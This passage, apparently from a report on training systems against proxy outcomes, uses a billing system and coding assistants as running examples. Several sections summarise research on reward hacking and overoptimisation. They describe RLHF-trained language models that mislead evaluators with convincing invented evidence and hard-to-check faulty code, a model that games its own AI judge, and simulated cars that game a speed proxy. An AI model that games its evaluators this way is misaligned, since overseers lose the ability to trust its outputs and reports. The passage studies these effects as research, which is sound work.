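Real delays may also not follow an exponential distribution. Yoshikawa and Imai point out that conversion delays are often periodic. Disputes might similarly bunch at the end of the month, when clients check their accounts. Their model sets evenly spaced points along the time axis and learns how likely a conversion is around each one, depending on the user and the advertisement. On real data, it predicted conversions better than the exponential version. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for the Entire Space Conversion Rate Prediction*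 (2020) uses a simpler method that sorts delays into daily slots, with a final slot for all delays beyond a chosen limit.

Other methods keep an ordinary prediction model and correct the data. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) describes Twitter's system for predicting clicks on video advertisements, where even a five-minute delay in updating the model could do serious damage. Twitter therefore added each advertisement to the training data immediately, marked as not clicked, and added a second record marked as clicked if the user clicked later. A clicked advertisement appears twice, once with the wrong label. If a share *p* of users eventually click, the share of records marked as clicked is *b* = *p*/(1 + *p*), so a model trained on these records underestimates clicks. The developer can recover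 the true share with *p* = *b*/(1 − *b*).

The Twitter team also tested importance weighting, which weights each record by the ratio of its true frequency to its frequency in the training data. For September's charges at ten days old, each dispute would count as about 6.5 disputes and each undisputed charge as 0.97 of one. Yasui and Fujita (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, prove that such weights are consistent, meaning that the estimates approach the right answer as data accumulate. Their method also beat the existing one in offline and online tests.

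In live tests at Twitter, the best corrections earned 55% more revenue per thousand advertisement requests than training on the uncorrected labels. Chapelle's approach did best with a simple model on a public dataset, but the newer corrections all beat it with a neural network on 668 million Twitter records. Twitter's clicks arrive within minutes or hours, or about a day at most, so the billing company would probably gain less. Double records do not help with a version released last week, for example, because nearly all incoming disputes are still about charges made by earlier versions.

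### When the delays change

These corrections assume that new disputes will take as long to arrive as old ones did. But a new version of the billing system can make errors that are harder to spot, so clients take longer to dispute them. If clients took 120 days on average to dispute September's errors, about 29 disputes would arrive in the first ten days. Dividing by the old 15.4% would forecast 188 disputes, when 360 would eventually arrive. The forecast can also be too high. If the company opened an online dispute form and the average delay fell to 30 days, 102 disputes would arrive in the first ten days, and the forecast would be 665.

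The company can check for this by comparing each batch's disputes with the predicted curve as the batch ages. In the first case, the forecast would rise a little every week. But the check takes time, which the correction was meant to save.

The share of errors that clients ever dispute can also change, and waiting longer does not correct for this. If September's errors were subtle and clients disputed only 8% of them, the final count would be 72, lower than March's 80, even though the clerk had missed more than four times as many errors as in March.

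### Errors that nobody disputes

American health insurers publish figures on how often patients challenge their decisions, and auditors have independently checked some of those decisions. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled people, and they require advance approval for some treatments. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, the insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7% of those they reconsidered.

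Neither percentage measures the error rate, because the 80.7% covers only denials that someone chose to contest and the 11.5% leaves out wrong denials that patients accepted. If every overturned denial was a mistake and every upheld one was correct, the error rate could still be anywhere from 9%, if all the unappealed denials were correct, to 98%, if they were all mistakes. The appeals data alone cannot narrow that range. Even an overturned denial may not have been a mistake on the evidence available, because, as KFF notes, the original request may have lacked the required paperwork.

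The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) ran the kind of audit the billing company would run. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), staff randomly sampled 250 denials that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts checked the eligible cases against Medicare's rules. Where medical need was in question, a denial counted as wrong only if three physicians agreed that the patient needed the service. HHS OIG estimated that 13.3% of denied requests had met the rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%). Across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2019, patients appealed 7.5% of denials, and the insurers overturned more than 80% of those.

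In 13.3% of denials, the request had met the rules. Only 2.8% of all denials were both wrong in this way and reversed within three months, so about four in five of the wrong denials still stood. The auditors could not say whether regulators would consider all of these denials improper, because the guidance on insurers' own clinical criteria was vague. A stricter or looser standard would change the 13.3% but not the appeals figures.

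The share of appeals that succeed also varies with the service and the appeals process. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* found that 19 insurers reversed 95% of appealed denials for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024, though patients had appealed only 18% of the denials. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that the same insurers reversed 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals.

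KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compares large insurers across three markets in 2025. The insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in the Affordable Care Act insurance marketplaces. Some of the difference may come from automatic independent review, which only Medicare Advantage has among the three. When an insurer in that market upholds a denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, which may encourage the insurer to look harder at the appeal.

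Patients also differ in whether they know they can complain. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counts about 85 million denied claims for treatment already given by in-network doctors and hospitals. Patients appealed about three in every thousand, and insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered. In a KFF survey, 34% of people with marketplace plans knew they could take an appeal to an outside body, compared with 58% of those on Medicare. The low appeal rate in marketplace plans is therefore weak evidence that insurers made good decisions.

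Late data can also contain ordinary errors. Lo, Long and colleagues published *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* in January 2025, and KFF had to revise it 14 months later because the government had corrected the data.

Billing disputes are also biased, because clients have little reason to report a charge that is too low. If half of the missed errors were undercharges, a company that relied on disputes would find almost none of them, and a system trained to avoid disputes could learn to charge too little. Clients may also dispute correct charges. If they disputed just 1% of the roughly 9,000 correct charges in March, they would add about 90 disputes, more than the 80 that came from real errors.

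### Results that an override hides

An override replaces the system's action with a person's, so nobody sees what the system's action would have led to. Suppose the system proposes a charge of $5,000, the clerk lowers it to $4,000 and the client pays without complaint. The company does not know whether the client would have disputed $5,000.

Researchers call outcome data like this selective labels, because earlier decisions determined which outcomes anyone could see. The missing cases are not a random sample, since the clerk overrides the charges that look wrong. Suppose the system proposes 400 late fees in a month and half of them are mistakes. The clerk knows this fault well, removes 190 of the 200 wrong fees and leaves the correct ones alone. Clients receive 210 late fees, of which ten are wrong, and dispute four. A model trained on those disputes would predict that clients dispute about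 2% of late fees. If the company stopped reviewing late fees as a result, all 200 wrong ones would go out and clients would dispute about 80, or 20% of all late fees.

Disputes therefore cannot simply replace overrides in training. The override is the only evidence the company has about the 190 fees the clerk removed, unless it audits them against the contracts. A lender has no equivalent document to show whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

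A lender's algorithm might wrongly rate self-employed applicants as bad risks and refuse them all. The lender would then never see them repay, so retraining the algorithm on the lender's own loan records could not correct the mistake. Copus, Spackman and Laqueur (2025), in *Error in the Loop*, argue that human overrides can help here even when most of them are errors. When a loan officer overrides a refusal, the lender gains a record of whether that kind of applicant repays. Overriding an approval has the opposite effect, because the lender loses the repayment record that the loan would have produced.

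Copus and colleagues tested the idea with data on parole, credit and law school admissions. In all three, simulated human overrides of the algorithm's denials significantly improved the predictive value of the new data. They propose that institutions let people override denials but not approvals. They think this would be politically feasible because the public most wants human oversight when an algorithm denies someone a benefit.

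Their case is strongest for keeping an algorithm accurate over many rounds of retraining. It is weaker as a general rule for overrides, because collecting the data can harm people. A parole board that releases someone against the algorithm's recommendation learns from the result, but the result may be a new crime. A ban on overriding approvals would also stop officials from acting on a danger that the algorithm cannot detect. The people whom officials choose to release or lend to may have qualities that are missing from the algorithm's data, so their results could be a poor guide to everyone else it refused. An institution that can tolerate some mistakes could learn more reliably by approving a small random sample of the people its algorithm would refuse.

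### What a renewal can be credited to

The renewal rate can rise even while billing gets worse. Suppose an increase in billing errors would lower the renewal rate from 85% to 82%, but a competitor raises its prices in the same year, which adds five points. The rate would rise to 87%, and the company might credit its new billing system.

Randomly assigning clients to versions would remove this confusion on average, because both groups would face the same competitor. But the company has only 200 contracts, too few to detect most plausible effects. Without random assignment, even a much larger company could not tell from its renewal rate alone how much its billing system had affected renewals.

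A renewal also gives little guidance about individual decisions. At March's rate of missed errors, about 12 of the 600 charges each client receives in a year are wrong. If a client left and the company labelled all 600 as failures, it would mislabel about 588 correct charges.

Advertising companies settle similar questions by convention. *Attribution Modeling Increases Efficiency of Bidding in Display Advertising* (Diemert, Meynet and colleagues, 2017) describes pay-per-sale arrangements in which the advertiser attributes each sale to one or more of the advertisements that came before it. In one example from Google, a sale is credited to the last click in the previous 15 days or, if there was none, to the last advertisement the user saw in the previous 10 days. This rule provides a clear basis for payment, but it does not show that the last click caused the sale. Similarly, a billing company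 could credit each renewal to the most recent invoice, but it would not learn which charges had affected the renewal.

### When the record is wrong in a consistent direction

Label bias means that the outcome in the data differs systematically from the outcome that matters. Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in 'Kitchen Sink' Approaches to Data* (2024) gives two examples. Courts want to predict future crime but use models that predict future arrests, and police arrest people more readily in some neighbourhoods than in others. Hospitals choose patients for extra care using models that predict medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. White patients are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick Black patients, so their care costs more and they appear to need more of it.

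More data do not necessarily help. The study behind the article is by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues (2024), *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Let *Y* be the outcome that matters and *Y*′ the recorded one. One model predicts *Y*′ from some information *X*, and a second model also uses an extra fact, *Z*. Measured against the true outcome *Y*, the second model's average squared error minus the first's is

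E[Var(*Y*′ | *X*)] − E[Var(*Y*′ | *X*, *Z*)] − 2·E[Cov(*Ŷ*, *Y* | *X*)]

where *Ŷ* is the second model's prediction. The first two terms together measure how much *Z* helps to predict the record, and their difference is never negative. The last term measures how closely the prediction follows the truth among cases with the same *X*. If *Z* helps to predict the record but has no relation to the truth, or the opposite relation, adding it makes the model worse at predicting what matters.

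In the arrest example, suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood and the other in a lightly policed one. If neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, the person from the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer crimes, since each crime there was more likely to lead to an arrest. But that person is more likely to be arrested in future. Adding neighbourhood to a model's inputs will therefore make it better at predicting arrests and worse at predicting crime.

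The researchers found a similar effect in the hospital case, where a model with 128 predictors identified more high-need patients than one with 150. They also proved that using all the available information is best when the record differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the predictors. A developer therefore needs to know whether the errors in an outcome measure are random or follow a pattern.

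Large clients with their own accounts departments probably catch and dispute more of their billing errors than small clients do. Suppose each group receives 100 wrong charges, and the large clients dispute 70 while the small clients dispute 10. The average dispute rate is still the 40% assumed earlier, but if the company trained its system to reduce disputes, correcting the large clients' errors would earn seven times as much reward as correcting the small clients' errors. Billing for small clients could then get much worse before the dispute count showed it.

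## How optimising a proxy can lower the true outcome

Because outcome data arrives late and is incomplete, the billing company will probably keep training its system on the clerk's decisions. Accepted charges in its records may tend to be better than overridden ones, but changes that raise acceptance won't necessarily tend to raise quality. Even if they do, training the system as hard as possible for acceptance can still make its charges worse.

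### A two-variable example

Suppose each charge has two properties. Correctness, *c*, is how well the charge matches the contract. Surface appeal, *s*, is how tidy and routine it looks. The clerk has little time, so appearance counts for twice as much as correctness in the score that decides acceptance:

*A* = *c* + 2*s*

Appeal slightly lowers the quality of the charge for the client, because a tidier invoice leaves out details that the client needs:

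*Q* = *c* − 0.5*s*

Suppose also that *c* and *s* vary independently across the company's existing charges, with variances of 4 and 1. The covariance of *A* and *Q* is 4 − 1 = 3, and their variances are 8 and 4.25, so their correlation is 3/√(8 × 4.25), or about 0.51. A charge that scores one point higher on acceptance averages 0.375 points higher on quality. The correlation is positive only because correctness varies more than appeal does.

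Suppose the developer has a fixed budget of effort to divide between correctness (*c*) and appeal (*s*), so that *c* + *s* = 10. Moving one unit of effort from correctness to appeal raises *A* by 1 and lowers *Q* by 1.5. Every reallocation that raises acceptance therefore lowers quality, even though the two are positively correlated across charges. Maximising acceptance puts all the effort into appeal, which gives *A* = 20 and *Q* = −5, compared with *A* = 10 and *Q* = 10 if all the effort goes into correctness.

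This can happen even when past updates have usually raised both acceptance and quality. Suppose the company had no fixed budget and made ten updates, eight of which added a unit of correctness and two a unit of appeal. All ten raised acceptance, and eight also raised quality. But each appeal update raised acceptance by two points, while each correctness update raised it by only one. A training process that selects the update with the largest gain in acceptance would therefore choose appeal every time.

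### The surrogate paradox

Medical researchers have studied this problem because drug trials often measure a surrogate, such as blood pressure, that responds sooner than the outcome of interest. In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) shows that this can happen even when improving the surrogate causes the outcome to improve.

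For example, a new billing version might raise acceptance by three points. If each point adds 0.2 points to the renewal rate because invoices go out faster, the renewal rate rises by 0.6 points. But if the same version also annoys clients by merging several fees into one unexplained total, and this lowers the renewal rate by two points, the rate falls by 1.4 points overall.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox:

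- Cases with a higher surrogate have outcomes at least as good.
- The treatment does not lower the surrogate.
- Among cases with the same surrogate value, the treatment does not make the outcome worse.

The last of these conditions does not hold for the billing system's decline between March and September. We can treat the two months as two versions in a fair test, with the correctness of the system's charge as the outcome. Acceptance rose from 90.2% to 93.15%, and in both months accepted charges were far more likely to be correct than overridden ones. But the share of accepted charges that were correct fell from 97.8% to 90.3%. The company can check this condition only by auditing charges that the clerk accepted.

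An average can also hide harm to some clients. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes work by Ma and colleagues that bounds the share of individuals whose outcome could worsen even as their surrogate improves.

### Goodhart's law and the over-optimisation curve

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) credits the modern wording to Hoskin in 1996 and notes that Campbell had published similar ideas in 1969.

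Gao and colleagues measured how the effect grows as a developer optimises harder. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against one of these proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

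They used two methods of optimisation. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from what it originally produced. The gold score, starting from zero, followed

best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

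reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

where α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the proxy would not know when to stop. The best-of-*n* formula held up well in a test with *n* as high as 60,000, although the researchers had chosen it using values up to 1,000. Larger proxies and more training data made the decline less severe.

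Some newer methods train a model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits those methods too, so the billing company could not avoid the problem by training directly on the clerk's decisions.

These experiments probably understate the risk for a company that cares about late outcomes, because the gold model both supplied the training labels and defined success. In billing terms, the researchers measured how well a system optimised against a *prediction* of the clerk would please the real clerk. They did not measure the further gap that the clerk's own mistakes would add, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work.

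### Why the true outcome stops rising

Chance makes a proxy overstate improvements. Suppose overrides track mistakes faithfully, and the company tests 20 versions for a month and keeps the one with the lowest override rate. The winner is probably good, but it has probably also been lucky. If the proxy is the true value *X* plus independent noise *Z*, and both follow normal distributions, the expected true value for a version with proxy score *x̂* is

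E[*X* | *x̂*] = E[*X*] + (*x̂* − E[*X*] − E[*Z*]) · Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*))

If the versions' true override rates have a standard deviation of 0.6 points and chance adds noise of 0.3 points, the fraction at the end is 0.36/0.45, or 0.8. A version that looks one point better than average is then really about 0.8 points better. The fraction reduces the gain but cannot turn it into a loss. Gao and colleagues point out that the gold score would never have fallen if this were the only effect. Either the noise was of a different kind, or there was another effect.

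One possible cause is heavy-tailed errors in the proxy, meaning that very large errors are much more common than a normal distribution allows. Suppose a developer generates many candidate versions whose true quality follows a normal distribution. The proxy measures quality exactly, except that for one candidate in 1,000 a fault adds ten standard deviations to the score. The top scorer among 100 candidates is on average 2.3 standard deviations better than a typical candidate. Among 1,000, it is only 1.4 better, because the top scorer is often a candidate with the fault. If errors had no upper limit and a heavy enough tail, choosing the top scorer from a very large number of candidates would select almost entirely for error, and its expected quality would fall back to the average.

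Quality can fall below average only if whatever raises the proxy also does harm, which often happens when the proxy leaves out something important. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow of human drivers. The aim was to shorten total commute time, but the cars were trained only on a proxy, average speed. They blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The result was about 25 times worse on the true measure than ordinary driving. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a proxy that put too much weight on the cost of insulin led to results about eight times worse for patients' health than the starting policy. Likewise, a clerk's approval may not reflect whether the client can understand the invoice, so a billing system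 trained on approval could produce invoices that clerks accept more often but clients find less clear.

Optimisation also pushes a system outside the range of past data. Average speed looked like a good proxy in ordinary traffic because human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to always reward length, and a language model trained on it will keep lengthening its answers after this stops helping. They expect that such failures caused most of the decline in their gold scores.

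A reviewer's mistakes do more damage when they follow a pattern. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with another AI model judging the answers. In training, one model correctly named the capitals of 12 former states, but a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. On new questions, the trained model refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had previously known, including Yugoslavia's. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of them right, which shows that it still knew most of them.

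To confirm the cause, the researchers set the verdicts on those 12 answers by hand under a more lenient grader. Refusals rose from 5% with all 12 accepted to 90% with all 12 rejected. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal that the model had given up on a whole category of questions. When a judge wrongly *accepted* individual answers, the model mostly memorised each one for its own question, and only 9% of the effect carried over to new questions.

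A clerk who habitually removes a correct surcharge from one kind of contract might teach the system to stop proposing it. Overrides would fall, and no client would dispute the missing fee.

### Training that makes errors harder to notice

Training can also lower the reviewer's detection rate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. The training rewards were automatic stand-ins for human approval, but people judged the answers from before and after training. Thirty-five people judged answers about long passages, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged computer programs, with ten minutes for each.

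| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Detection rate before | Detection rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Reading, with a reward model built from chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not become lazier. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

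Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). They found that the original code for the reading task cut the passages so short that about 87% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, and that the reward model never saw the passage. The language model therefore had little chance of answering correctly and could earn more reward only by sounding convincing.

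They repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They then brought back the shortened passages and again hid the passage from the reward model, but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, which suggests the original result is fragile. They did not rerun the other two experiments or repeat the human study.

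Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They say truncating long inputs is common when computing power is limited, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model because people short of time cannot check long documents either.

The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. But billing does resemble a setting where the judge cannot see the evidence, because a clerk with 58 seconds per charge will rarely open the contract. Unlike the model in the original experiment, the billing system usually has access to the contract, so it can also gain acceptance by being correct.

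Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar effect with AI judges. A small language model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers and trained on those verdicts. Zhou kept its accuracy low by preventing it from reasoning step by step. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers that the judge rejected fell from 35% to 9%. Rewarding correct answers instead did not inflate the pass rate in this way.

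Adding judges did not solve the problem, as judges from three different model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers when all three had to agree. A single judge told to recompute and check accepted 72%. Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing cut that to about 1%, which supports having the billing company's second reviewer work out each charge independently. However, this method depends on the judge being able to solve the problem, and it made a weak judge of computer code slightly worse.

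Zhou's analysis also shows how much room a system has to exploit its judge. In the notation used for overrides, with error rate *e*, detection rate *d* and false-override rate *f*,

acceptance rate − accuracy = *e*(1 − *d*) − (1 − *e*)*f*

This gap cannot exceed the error rate. When Zhou's models reasoned step by step and got 76–88% of answers right, the gap was only 9 to 13 percentage points. The billing system's gap was 0.2 points in March and 8.15 in September. Hidden errors can widen the gap less when a system is accurate, but the limit rises if training makes the system less accurate.

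### When a correlated proxy stays safe

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a proxy is safer when it correlates strongly with the true reward and the new system behaves much like the old one. Let *r* be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the old system's behaviour. Let χ² be the chi-squared divergence, which is zero if the new system behaves exactly like the old one and grows quickly if it does things the old one rarely did. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the old system,

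true gain ≥ (1/*r*) · [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) · χ²)]

Suppose a new version stops producing the half of outputs with the lowest acceptance scores and produces the other half twice as often. Then χ² is 1, and if the scores follow a normal distribution, the proxy rises by 0.80 standard deviations. With a correlation *r* of 0.9, the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.40. With a correlation of 0.51, as in the two-variable example, the lower limit is −0.12, so quality might still rise, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The guarantee also doesn't cover behaviour that the old system never produced, and the company would need late outcomes to estimate *r*.

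The theorem suggests subtracting a penalty from the reward as the system moves away from its old behaviour. In the traffic simulator, the best version of this penalty roughly halved the total commute cost compared with ordinary driving. In the diabetes simulator, penalising changes in individual doses brought no improvement over the starting policy, because slightly smaller doses added up to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. A penalty that also covered the glucose levels patients reached improved the true measure by about a third. Similarly, a billing system could change each charge only slightly and still greatly alter a client's yearly total.

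These are best-case results, because the researchers reported the penalty strength that did best on the true reward, and a company would not know that strength in advance. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like early stopping in their experiments and did not raise the highest achievable gold score. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains a system against a set of plausible proxies, so that the system gains less by exploiting the flaws of any one of them.

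How hard a developer can safely optimise also depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the true gain:

true gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and *p* is the share of possible responses relevant to a given request. The formula implies that *K* should grow only about as fast as the logarithm of *pM*. A larger *K* brings no further guaranteed gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Additional comparisons also quickly become less valuable. With *p* at 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about a fifth.

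The predicted effect of the amount of data closely matched the results of experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, even when noise had reversed a third of the labels. But those experiments again used the same model to supply the labels and to measure success. More data on the clerk's decisions would help the billing company predict those decisions, but it would not correct the clerk's mistakes. A small set of expert judgements could help correct them. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which adding plentiful proxy data reduces the number of expert examples a model needs.

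### How often effects reverse in practice

Experience at large online platforms is more reassuring. Most of the experts at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe thought that a change that raises a measure in a short experiment usually raises it in the long run too, and they did not consider reversals a common problem. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find any experiment in which a significant effect had later become significant in the opposite direction. Netflix's comparison of early and later launch decisions also suggests that reversals are uncommon.

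The participants thought published accounts exaggerate how often reversals happen because reversals are more interesting. They also agreed that systematic public evidence is scarce. Long experiments are expensive, and teams usually end ordinary tests early when effects are very large, so the long-run record leaves out many of the changes that moved a metric most.

Reversals were more common in three areas: changes to how a platform judges content quality or relevance, aggressive monetisation in games, and some pricing experiments. Aggressive monetisation raises revenue at first but then drives players away. In pricing, Airbnb found that differences in how far ahead guests book can give short-run and long-run effects opposite signs. The best-documented cases involve quality and relevance.

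| Platform | Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Sent people only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
| Facebook | Removed some quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group | After one month, impressions were up about 0.4% | After two years, the group was less active |
| YouTube | Demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time had recovered and was higher than in the holdout group |
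| Bing | Deliberately showed less relevant search results | People put more effort into refining their searches | People gradually came back less often |

In Facebook's ranking test, which it called the minimal integrity holdout, switching off the terms that demoted clickbait and pages built mainly to show advertisements had the largest effects. At Bing, a team that counted searches as a sign of engagement could have mistaken users' extra searches for success.

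Reversals are rare overall, but that should not reassure the billing company much, because its system sets prices and brings in revenue, and two of the three problem areas involve prices or revenue. The experiments also mostly measured ordinary product changes, which people had designed for various reasons. They are therefore evidence that a change which raises an early measure will usually help later, but they are weak evidence about a model trained directly to maximise that measure. Training can test far more variations than a product team can, and it keeps whichever ones score highest, including any that exploit a fault in the measure. Facebook's integrity holdout is probably the closest of these cases to such training, since removing the quality terms left the ranking more dependent on predicted engagement. The reward hacking that Cursor found in its coding models, and the experience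 of OpenAI and Meta with chat models, are more direct evidence of what happens when a company trains on users' reactions.

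## Coding assistants trained on accepted and rejected suggestions

Coding tools are the best-documented case of training an AI system on whether users accept its output. Programmers accept or reject suggestions throughout the working day, and several toolmakers have published what they rewarded, what improved and what went wrong. Researchers have also tracked AI-written code for months after people accepted it, so acceptance can be compared with later reverts and bug fixes.

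### How Cursor Tab came to suggest less

Cursor is a code editor built around AI, which took the name Grok Build in November 2026, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. In September 2025 Jackson and colleagues explained its training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 when Tab shows nothing. If a suggestion has a probability *p* of acceptance, the expected reward for showing it is

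0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Showing the suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward exactly when *p* is above 25%. The expected reward is 0.15 at 40% and −0.15 at 10%, where showing nothing scores better. More generally, if acceptance earns a reward of *a* and rejection a penalty of *b*, the threshold is *b*/(*a* + *b*).

The training method, a policy gradient, gradually steers Tab away from suggestions that programmers tend to reject, so nobody has to calculate *p*. Cursor takes only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect responses for the next step, which keeps the data fresh. In 2022, GitHub Copilot instead used a separate model to score each suggestion on 11 features, including the programming language and the programmer's last response, and didn't show any that scored below 15%.

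Hiding weak suggestions can greatly raise the acceptance rate without improving any suggestion. Suppose that in 100 places where Tab could suggest something, 40 suggestions have a 60% chance of acceptance and 60 have a 15% chance. If Tab shows them all, programmers accept 24 + 9 = 33 of them, or 33%. If it shows only the 40 stronger ones, they accept 24, or 60%. The total reward rises from 8 to 14, but programmers lose nine suggestions they would have used.

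Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Rejections changed more. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, they would have fallen from 70 to about 49 for every 100 suggestions the old model made. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code, so each accepted suggestion may have become more useful as well.

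GitHub published similar figures for Copilot's next edit suggestions feature, which it updated three times in 2025. The last column below multiplies the two published changes, again assuming both are relative.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | No change |
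| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% |

The April release had the smallest rise in the acceptance rate and by far the largest rise in accepted suggestions. A team that ranked the releases by acceptance rate would have put it last.

The other releases may still have been improvements. In May, GitHub made Copilot offer suggestions less often because developers had complained of getting too many, which can break their concentration. The rate at which developers hid suggestions then fell by 20%, and by another 26% in November.

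Whether fewer interruptions are worth the lost suggestions depends on how much time an accepted suggestion saves and a rejected one wastes. Tab's simplified reward gives an acceptance three times the weight of a rejection. If an accepted suggestion instead saved ten seconds and a rejected one wasted one second, the right threshold for showing a suggestion would be a 1/11 chance of acceptance, or about 9%. Hiding the 60 weaker suggestions in the example would then lose programmers 39 seconds. If a rejection wasted three seconds, hiding the same 60 would save 63 seconds. The acceptance rate rises from 33% to 60% in both cases.

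*When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) defines the value of a suggestion by its effect on the total time needed to write the code. The researchers tested a filter on records of 168,000 suggestions shown to 535 programmers. It could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions, and the programmers had rejected 95% of those. They would have been interrupted less often and lost little more than one accepted suggestion per 100 shown.

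Acceptance also depends on who sees the suggestion. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found higher acceptance rates among developers and projects with a history of accepting suggestions, and among people using older versions of their editor. A tool could therefore raise its acceptance rate by suggesting less to people who rarely accept, even if they would have found some of the withheld suggestions useful.

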